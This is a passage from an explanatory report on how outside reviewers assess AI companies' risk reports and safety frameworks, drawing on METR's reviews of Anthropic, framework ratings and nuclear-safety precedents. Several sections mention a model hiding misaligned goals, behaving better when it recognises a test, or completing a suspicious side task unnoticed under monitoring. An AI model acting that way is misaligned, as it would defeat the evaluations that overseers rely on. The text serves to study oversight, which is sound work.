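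A company's answers can make a reviewer more or less worried. In METR's March 2026 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. It disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had looked over the missing ones, and METR became less concerned. Anthropic also disclosed problems with an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes nobody had caught.

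### Repeating a test or replacing it

A reviewer can also run tests. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on outside assessments distinguishes between confirming a developer's work and testing the same question by different methods. To confirm a result, the reviewer might rerun the developer's test, check the scoring and recalculate the totals. This finds mistakes and false reports, but it cannot reveal that the developer chose the wrong test. Using a different method can reveal this, as when the Michigan researchers scored the sepsis model only on warnings that came early enough to be useful.

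Repeating a company's own test usually takes fewer resources than checking the claim with a different method, and the results are easier to interpret. If the repeated test gives a different result, somebody made a mistake or the conditions differed. When two different methods disagree, both teams may have done their work correctly, and the reviewer has to find out which result better reflects the danger in question.

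METR's "time horizon" measurements are an example of a different method. They estimate the longest software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR did not make these measurements for its reviews of Anthropic, but they gave it evidence about the models' abilities that did not depend on Anthropic's tests or its employees' impressions.

### Grades and corrections

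METR gives each major claim three grades: whether the company presented its evidence clearly and fully, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. It also sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the main conclusion, while a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion.

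Grading each claim separately reveals disagreements that an overall verdict would hide. In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible." But METR recorded its view as "Uncertain" on one of the four general claims behind that conclusion, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. One reason was that the model might recognize a test and behave better during it. The conclusion could still hold because Anthropic had also argued that the model was not capable enough to take ambitious harmful actions under monitoring. A reader who saw only the verdict would not know how much it depended on that second argument.

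The company can correct factual errors before publication. This is necessary because outsiders misread internal documents, but it can turn into negotiation. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic improved its report and explained some points privately, and a few of the final issues were new. Readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from better evidence and how much from persuasion.

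METR has since found a good solution by publishing two reviews. METR (2026) released separate assessments of the Opus 4.6 report as it stood on February 11 and on March 3, each with an appendix on the differences. It did the same for the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, and recommends that readers use the original review. The original is more informative about the company's own standards because it describes the argument before METR helped improve it.

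### Choices in a compliance review

In a compliance review, the reviewer compares conduct with a text rather than evidence with a claim. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, set out six choices that someone has to make:

- who conducts the review
- which sources of information the reviewer uses
- how the reviewer assesses compliance
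- what the public learns about the result
- how the findings affect decisions about developing and releasing models
- when reviews take place

For each choice they suggest a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version, so a company can start small and do more later. They also discuss the drawbacks, including leaks, expense and damage to the company's reputation.

These choices could have determined whether a reviewer discovered the unfiltered contractor chats. In a minimal review, the reviewer might read Anthropic's written policy on exemptions, ask the responsible manager whether staff followed it, and give the board a yes or no once a year. If the manager did not know that the filters were off, the reviewer would find nothing. In a comprehensive review, the reviewer might make unannounced checks, comparing a list of every platform on which the models run with the record of which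 filters were active, and require the company to fix any gap before its next release.

A reviewer who reports only a pass or fail would treat Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing a round of tests in 2024 the same as eleven months without bioweapon filters. Grading breaches by severity avoids this, but it requires the reviewer to judge how dangerous each breach was as well as whether it happened.

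### The survey of 16 employees

METR applied most of this procedure to a short argument when it reviewed the automated-research section of the February 2026 report. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. An important part of its evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about what the model could do.

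One of the survey's weaknesses was that the lowest answer respondents could choose was "under 50%." An employee who thought the chance was 1% and another who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 answers in the lowest category could not show that the probability was very low.

The sample was also small. If 17% of the whole staff disagreed, 16 employees picked at random would still all answer no about 5% of the time, because 0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05. The employees who disagreed might be the ones who used the model for the hardest work.

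Anthropic followed up with five of the respondents, which could have skewed the result if it chose them because their answers were worrying. One respondent never directly answered the question at issue, and Anthropic's summary counted the missing answer as a no. Removing that person only changes the result from 17% to 18%. The miscount matters more for what it suggests about how carefully Anthropic handled the rest of the evidence, and readers of the summary could not have spotted it.

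METR also objected to the survey's framing and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately. In METR's own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

The most important objection was to Anthropic's reasoning, which addressed models that fully automate research. A model could speed up AI development a great deal while people still directed the work. Even if every respondent truthfully said that the model could not replace a researcher, the company could still be moving much faster toward more dangerous models.

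METR found significant problems with the rigor of the analysis and the presentation of the evidence in Anthropic's report. It recommended a larger survey with finer answer options and different framing, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report alone. It nevertheless agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields since its release.

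### A right conclusion with inadequate evidence

Flaws in a report's method matter even when its conclusion is correct. If the risk really was very low, the survey's poor answer options put nobody in danger. But a company will use the same method on its next model, and a method that returns "very low" whatever the truth will miss the first dangerous model. If readers hear only that METR agreed with the conclusion, they may trust the survey next time.

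The timing of the evidence is another reason to keep the judgments separate. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, so it could not have justified the release. METR's March review had the same weakness, since METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer does not have this evidence when assessing a model before release or a model that the company uses only internally.

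A company could also present careful tests, reason well from them and still be wrong, because the danger came from something no one had thought to test. A reviewer should then give the report good grades for evidence and reasoning while disagreeing with its conclusion. If the reviewer gave only one overall grade, companies would have less reason to improve weak evidence whenever their conclusion happened to be right.

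### What METR found as its access changed

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Date of review | Subject | Materials seen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, interviews | Risk very low; some claims overconfident |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak |
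| 2026, on the February report | Automated research | The report and some non-public material | Risk very low; evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Risk probably low; report far from able to rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Private report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | Risk low; early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

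METR had less access for its October 2026 review than for its first one. Even so, the internal report contained examples missing from the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

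A verdict that a model is safe because its abilities are limited holds only while they stay limited, so the speed of progress matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that speed. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They had benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys and interviews with staff.

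METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Mowshowitz notes that including the latest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that someone with access only to public models could have argued that the underlying rate had not changed.

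According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's threshold has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. METR's range runs from well below double to well above it, so the data do not settle whether Anthropic met the first condition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Around the same time, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

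METR had criticized the February report for overlooking this acceleration. Anthropic's staff said most of it came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, so a report that considered only full automation could have missed it.

The evidence again included staff surveys. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called such answers hard to interpret and used them only as a check on its other evidence.

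Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, tested whether the figure of 12 was consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so if the growth of computing power has not sped up, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so labor must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

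That is close to 12, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because different assumptions would give a very different number. The calculation is still a useful test, because the survey could have failed it. If employees had reported becoming only 20% more productive, a doubling of progress would have been hard to attribute to AI.

With greater access, METR conducted a different type of review and reached different findings. In the earlier reviews, it mainly assessed Anthropic's argument. In November it made its own estimate and disagreed with the company about whether the models might have crossed a threshold. This test was not fully independent, because METR measured progress with Anthropic's own index and scores. The five reviews also cannot isolate the effect of access, because the models were becoming more capable over the same period. The public version omits most of the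 evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can check less of the November assessment than of the short review of the survey.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry. His 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a very hot pipe, and that the danger had existed for many years.

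The Nimrod had a safety case, a document that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Safety cases are aviation's closest equivalent to an AI company's risk report. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defense technology company, as independent adviser. Its purpose was to find hazards like the one that destroyed the aircraft, but Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and missed the most important dangers.

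BAE Systems presented the work as finished when it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified." According to Haddon-Cave, the company did not tell the ministry how many hazards remained. QinetiQ attended the important meetings but did not ask the questions that would have revealed the gap. It then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

QinetiQ could have seen that the safety case was incomplete by counting the open hazards, which required no secret documents or advanced methods. A reviewer of an AI company can guard against the same failure by publishing a list of what it read and a grade for every major claim, as METR has done, because readers can then easily notice a claim without a grade. Such a list does not prove that anyone read the documents carefully, but having to publish one would have forced QinetiQ either to read them or to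 make a false statement.

Haddon-Cave also criticized a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. METR was more careful when it used a few weeks without incidents as evidence about Opus 4.6, because it said openly how much it relied on them. But the Nimrod's record was much longer, and it still falsely reassured people about a rare combination of faults. A period without incidents after release is good evidence against frequent failures but not against rare ones.

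### When a company wants to mislead the reviewer

The procedure works best with a careless or overconfident company. Such a company will usually answer a direct question truthfully, and its mistakes tend to leave inconsistencies that a reviewer can find. But a company that intends to deceive can supply an argument, evidence and answers that are consistent with each other.

METR's checklist gives the example of a company with a 10% chance of having a certain problem. If half the companies with the problem would admit it when asked, an answer of "no" lowers the chance to about 5%. If none would admit it, the chance stays at 10%. A written answer still has some value, because it turns an omission into a false statement that could later embarrass the company or expose it to legal action.

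METR has been open about how much its November assessment depended on Anthropic. "Our pipeline of information was relatively narrow," it wrote, in a passage The Indian Express quotes, and Anthropic refused a small number of its requests for data. Much of the information came through two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and gave METR feedback. METR considered them the best informed people at the company on the subject, so they were a sensible choice. But if they had misled METR, or sincerely shared a mistaken view, METR would have had few other sources to correct them.

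METR also wrote that its understanding of possible bottlenecks, the limits that might slow further progress, "changed several times as we received more detailed information." A dishonest company could therefore influence METR's view by choosing which details to provide and when to stop, though there is no sign that Anthropic tried to manipulate the result.

A reviewer can make deception harder by asking people on different teams the same question separately, or by requesting the original records behind a few figures chosen without notice. It can also check that it is testing the model the company uses, for example by sending the same prompts to the test copy and to the version employees use. These checks all require the access described earlier, which a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

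## Judging whether the framework itself is good enough

Even a company that answers every question honestly and keeps every promise can release a dangerous model if its framework is too weak. In an adequacy review, the reviewer looks for weaknesses in the rules themselves.

### What the reviewer has to examine

A reviewer can start with the framework's list of risks, because companies rarely test for dangers that their frameworks leave out. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk, rated twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Nine of them covered only two to four kinds of risk, and most gave no reasons for the choice. Cohere, a Canadian developer, did explain that it excluded nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves because it considers the research on their likelihood immature. A reviewer might answer that immature research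 is a reason to watch a risk more closely. None of the twelve companies committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet.

Thresholds have to be low enough to give the company time to act. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on some test, and scores rise by five points a month. The company tests every three months and needs two months to build new safeguards. In the worst case, a model crosses the threshold just after a test, and five months pass before the safeguards are ready. Scores rise by 25 points in that time, so the threshold should be no higher than 55. If the company tests every six months instead, as Anthropic chose to do in 2024, the threshold has to fall to 40. If scores then rise twice as fast, no threshold leaves enough time, and the company has to build the safeguards in advance.

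A threshold is also useless if no test result could show that a model has crossed it. SaferAI looks for a pair of measurements, one of danger and one of protection. For example, a company might promise that once a model answers half of a set of hazardous laboratory questions, its filters will stop 99% of attempts to get those answers. Most frameworks are much vaguer. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

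Frameworks need to describe safeguards with the same precision. Companies mostly address the danger that people lose control of a model by describing research they hope to do, rather than protections they will have in place. Several also measure their own risk against their competitors'. If every company allows itself to be as risky as the others, they can all become more dangerous without anyone breaking a rule.

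Finally, the reviewer has to find out whether the company can rewrite the rules when they become inconvenient. xAI included specific thresholds in a draft of its framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published that August, contained no such thresholds. SaferAI found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. Frameworks have to change as models and research change, but a reviewer can compare each version with the last and ask for the reason behind every change, especially when a model is close to the old limit.

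### Choosing a standard

The reviewer also needs a standard to judge the framework against, and nobody has settled on one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares frameworks with existing risk management standards, but its recommendations are for AI standards that don't exist yet.

The law sets a minimum standard for frameworks, though often a low one. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. New York and Illinois have similar laws. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The European Union's code of practice goes further by listing what a framework should contain. Companies can't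 easily dismiss a legal requirement as one critic's opinion, but meeting it shows only that a framework is lawful.

Other industries set a higher standard. SaferAI took its 65 criteria from practices in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, because the public may expect similar protection from AI companies. But those industries developed their practices over decades, often by learning from accidents, and AI companies may not get the chance to learn from a catastrophe. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. Companies therefore cannot argue that higher scores are impossible, although a framework made of the industry's best rules could still be inadequate.

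A rubric gives graders a fixed set of questions. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed an early one when only four companies had published frameworks. The three GovAI researchers chose seven criteria, each graded from A to F:

- Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it.
- Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it.
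- Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can confirm the answers.

The criteria come with 21 more specific indicators, such as whether thresholds include a safety margin. Credibility is the most important criterion for an adequacy review. To grade it, a reviewer traces how the company's tests and safeguards are supposed to reduce risk and checks for evidence at each step. Following common industry practice is not enough. Alaga and colleagues point out that the ideal framework might lean toward training no advanced models until somebody can formally verify that they are safe, a standard that even the best framework in the industry could fail to meet.

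Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. Experts could grade the frameworks in a survey, ideally with more than 20 participants. In a Delphi study, they would grade the frameworks, discuss their reasons and then grade again, though some might adopt the views of the most prominent participant. Auditors could also use the rubric with access to confidential information. All three methods depend on judgment, and Alaga and colleagues warn that different graders may give different scores.

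An expert panel relies even more on judgment, because its members can decide for themselves which considerations matter most. They can notice problems that aren't on any checklist, but readers will find it harder to tell why a company received its grade.

### Grades from public documents

Outsiders can grade a company's framework without its permission. The best-known grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, and sent each company a survey, which five answered.

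Seven reviewers then gave grades. Five are AI researchers: Stuart Russell at Berkeley, David Krueger at the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj at HEC Montréal, Sharon Li at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng at Renmin University. The others are Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford initiative, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew well and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

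SaferAI followed a stricter procedure in 2025. Two researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of the 65 criteria, and two others checked the results. SaferAI published a reason, and any supporting quotation, for each of the 780 scores.

| Company | Index, overall | Index, safety framework | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
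| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | not rated |
| DeepSeek | F | F | not rated |
| Mistral | F | F | not rated |
| G42 | not rated | not rated | 24% |

The other six companies that SaferAI rated scored between 8% and 18%. These scores are for the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026. The index uses evidence up to June 3, 2026.

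The comments are often more useful than the grades. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group and that Anthropic replace its descriptive thresholds with numerical ones. It could not tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from the executives, has the power to stop a release. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, which Axios reported under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alaga and colleagues had hoped that public grades would start a "race to the top," but on this point the leading companies got worse despite being graded.

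### How far to trust the grades

The two sets of grades put the five companies they share in almost the same order, with only Google DeepMind and Meta swapped (a rank correlation of 0.9). This agreement is weak evidence that both are right, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied the underlying evidence. AI Lab Watch, a separate website, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. It also counts things outside the framework, such as safety research, so the raters may disagree partly because they are measuring different things.

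Neither organization shows how much its graders disagreed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean everyone gave a C, or half the reviewers gave an A and half an F. SaferAI's researchers revised their scores until they had few disagreements, which makes the scores more consistent but hides how far apart they were initially. Both organizations could fix this with little effort by publishing the range of initial scores.

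Small differences between companies' scores probably mean little. SaferAI gives a company 25% for a criterion it has "partially addressed" and 50% for one it has "moderately addressed", and reasonable people could disagree about which applies. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising three of OpenAI's scores from 25% to 50% would add 1.2 points, enough to erase Anthropic's lead. The index has a similar problem. It gave DeepSeek an F for its framework and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, although none of them had published one and the institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation, which applies to all three.

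The choice of criteria can affect a score more than anything in the documents. An early assessment, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48% for their published policies, though Google DeepMind had not yet released a framework. It has since published one, which SaferAI scored at 20%.

The raters also have commitments. SaferAI's criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped write the ratings. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third. SaferAI disclosed this, and its advice may have made the framework safer, but a company should be expected to score well when its rater helped write its framework. The index's overall grades partly depend on whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call the institute organized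 in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Several reviewers have also taken public positions. Krueger, for example, initiated a well-known statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

Reviewers with strong views can still be right, and a strict panel should affect the companies' grades more than their ranking. But a company would find it harder to dismiss a panel that also included skeptics of extreme risk.

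The most serious limitation is the lack of inside information. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true. No one could have learned from Anthropic's framework that its bioweapon filters were off for the contractor chats. Even for the framework itself, SaferAI's ratings are good at finding missing commitments but poor at judging existing ones, because they measure only whether a company has made a commitment. SaferAI acknowledges that a company could score well with thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

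### The Reactor Safety Study

The American nuclear industry offers an example of a review that did examine the substance. In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began studying how likely a serious reactor accident was. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, led the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in January 1975, published the result that October as WASH-1400.

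No commercial reactor had ever melted down, so Rasmussen's team calculated the risk from the failure rates of individual parts rather than from past accidents. They used event trees to trace what would follow a problem such as a broken pipe, depending on whether each safety system worked or failed, and fault trees to work backward from a failure to its possible causes.

Suppose a reactor pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the reactor then melts down only if both backup pumps fail. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, both will fail one time in 10,000, and a meltdown will happen once in ten million years. But suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire in their electrical cables. Both pumps will then fail about one time in 1,000, and a meltdown will be roughly ten times as likely. The calculation can therefore be badly wrong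 even if the failure rate of each pump is right.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The commission's press release went much further, announcing that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities, and that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. The study also came with an Executive Summary, which politicians and the public read far more widely than the technical volumes.

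Critics objected to the calculations and to how the team had handled comments on its draft. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear regulation, wrote to the NRC with his own misgivings, particularly about the summary. In July 1977, the NRC set up a group of seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) spent a year reviewing the study and hearing testimony. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, they upheld its basic method and wanted the NRC to use it more. They praised the study for showing which accidents mattered most, including small leaks of cooling water and human errors, and criticized the NRC for paying too little attention to them. In March 1979, six months after their report, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to a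 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

Lewis and colleagues were much less impressed by the study's numbers. They could not say whether the estimated risk was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated range of uncertainty was too narrow. Their reasons were that the study had too little data on how often many parts failed, could not properly measure failures with a shared cause, used some incorrect statistical methods, and carried uncertainties through the calculation inconsistently. They were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

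Some of the study's errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. In 1975, a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems at once, but the operators improvised a way to keep the reactor cool. The study's estimates left out this kind of improvisation and sometimes used deliberately cautious figures. Nobody knew how to weigh these errors against the ones that made reactors look too safe.

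Operating experience could not settle the matter either. The largest commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 300 years without a meltdown, but if the true risk had been one in 100 per year, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. The study's estimate of the risk was 200 times lower than one in 100. One member, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, recorded that he doubted the method could ever provide high confidence that a risk was so far below what experience had shown.

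In its January 1979 response to the Lewis report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew any past endorsement of the original study's Executive Summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It told its staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the original study, and to check whether past licensing decisions had relied on the withdrawn numbers. Staff could still use the method to compare one accident or design with another. If they compared nuclear power with other dangers, they had to mention how hard it is to trust estimates far below the limit set by experience, which was von Hippel's point.

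### Why the Lewis review changed policy

EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, later pointed out that its own 1975 reviews had already found most of what the Lewis group found. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the study's range of uncertainty was too narrow, by a factor of 13, but argued that the study had probably overestimated the risk by a factor of 12. The NRC had kept defending the study after the industry's reviews, so the Lewis group must have offered more than good technical arguments.

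Part of the difference was the group's mandate. The NRC asked it to clarify what the study had achieved, assess other experts' comments, examine the current state of the method and recommend whether regulators should use it. The group could therefore reject the study's numbers while keeping the method. If the NRC had asked only whether Rasmussen's team had followed its procedures, the group might have found little wrong.

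The group's membership mattered too. The NRC chose past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had not been involved. They included an EPRI employee and scientists from universities, national laboratories and the Environmental Protection Agency. When such a group agrees that a study understated its uncertainty, neither side can easily attribute the finding to the other's bias. The group still had a conflict of interest, because Robert Budnitz took a senior research post at the NRC in August 1978, a month before it delivered its report. Lewis nevertheless wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group. The group also criticized the NRC harshly in its report, accusing some of the agency's staff of a "siege mentality."

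The group also focused its criticism on the reasoning. It objected that readers could barely follow the calculations, mainly because this prevented other experts from finding mistakes. A reviewer of an AI framework could examine a threshold in the same way. When a company concludes that a model below its threshold poses "low" risk, the reviewer could ask how wide the range of plausible risks is, which assumptions determine it, and whether one mistaken assumption could cause several safeguards to fail at once. Even if the company can't give a number, it could still describe how uncertain it is.

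Finally, the NRC was willing to act, with Congress watching. AI companies can ignore an unfavorable grade from a nonprofit much more easily than a report they requested themselves. A company's board could commission a mixed group to review its thresholds, and promise in advance to respond to each finding.

### The 2007 review of Japan's regulator

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, reviewed Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in June 2007. The team of ten senior regulators from nine countries had great expertise but only six days for its main visit. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the review as "neither an inspection nor an audit." It was meant to help regulators learn from each other. The team compared Japan's laws, organization and procedures with the IAEA's standards, using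 NISA's self-assessment, interviews and visits, including one to the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant.

The team praised Japan's comprehensive legal framework and its thorough investigation of past incidents. It recommended that Japan clarify how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, which checked NISA's work. It also advised NISA to do more about human and organizational causes of accidents and to keep its relations with the industry frank but formal.

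Its most questionable finding was that NISA was "effectively independent," even though it was attached to an agency that promoted nuclear energy, inside a ministry that did the same. The IAEA team suggested only that the law could make this independence clearer. The law did require the minister to put safety first, but that was weak evidence of what would happen when safety and promotion conflicted.

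The team did not set out to check whether Japan's plants could survive the worst earthquakes and tsunamis. Just over two weeks after the team left, an earthquake shook Kashiwazaki-Kariwa harder than the plant's designers had allowed for. In March 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down.

The IAEA's own 2015 report on the disaster blamed a widespread belief in Japan that such an accident was "simply unthinkable." Operators accepted this belief and regulators did not challenge it, according to NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable, Says IAEA Fukushima Report*. SHINE's *IAEA points out Fukushima failings* adds that the report also criticized unclear responsibilities among regulators, a problem the 2007 team had identified. A better response to that team's recommendations might not have saved the plant,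 since none of the main ones concerned tsunamis. The 2007 review was nonetheless reassuring about a system whose operators and regulators had not questioned its most important assumption.

Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator in 2012. Another IAEA team visited in 2016 and praised the new regulator's independence and greater powers, but found that inspections still needed to improve. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted that team, said the 2007 mission had raised the same problem and that Japan had never acted on it, according to *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016).

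## Who controls what is published

The International Atomic Energy Agency published its 2007 report on Japan, so anyone could later check whether the country had followed the advice. But whether readers can see an AI safety review, and how much of it, depends on a contract that the company and the reviewer usually sign before anyone knows the findings.

### Five terms in a reviewer's contract

A veto right and a redaction right give the company power over publication. Three other terms limit what it can do with that power.

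| Term | What it allows | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Veto right | The company can stop publication | A published review is one the company accepted; silence could mean a bad result or no review |
| Redaction right | The company can remove particular information | The conclusion is the reviewer's own, but evidence for or against it may be missing |
| Right to disclose redactions | The reviewer can report that the company removed something | Evidence is missing, but it may be trivial |
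| Right to say whether redactions mattered | The reviewer can report which conclusions depend on the missing material | Which conclusions the reader has to take on trust |
| Publication deadline | The reviewer can publish on a fixed date, whether or not the company is ready | Silence after that date is a warning |

A sponsor with a veto over publication can block unwelcome findings, though the veto may seem harmless when both sides expect good news. In 1987, the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. The contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. Dong found that the drugs were interchangeable, and a leading medical journal, *JAMA*, planned to print her paper in January 1995. She withdrew it after the manufacturer objected. The paper did not appear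 until 1997, when Drummond Rennie, an editor at the journal, described the dispute in *Thyroid Storm*.

A company's right to redact a review can be almost as powerful as a right to block it if it covers everything that isn't already public. The reviewer could then publish a conclusion but very little evidence for it. If the right covers only a few named categories, readers at least know what kind of information might be missing.

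Reviewers can make redactions much less worrying by stating whether the missing material affected their conclusions. METR stated in its Frontier Risk Report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. When a reader asked about METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed what was missing and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. The missing material included details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. But such statements are useful only if the contract also lets reviewers say when redactions did matter. Otherwise, a reviewer whose conclusions depended on missing evidence would have to stay silent, and few readers would notice.

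Without a deadline, a company with a right to redact can delay publication by querying one passage after another until a newer model has replaced the one under review. A fixed deadline, like those used in software security, could prevent this. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details even if the maker hasn't fixed it. Similarly, an external reviewer could give an AI company 30 days to propose redactions and then publish the review, leaving out any passage still in dispute and marking the gap.

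### What an approval is worth

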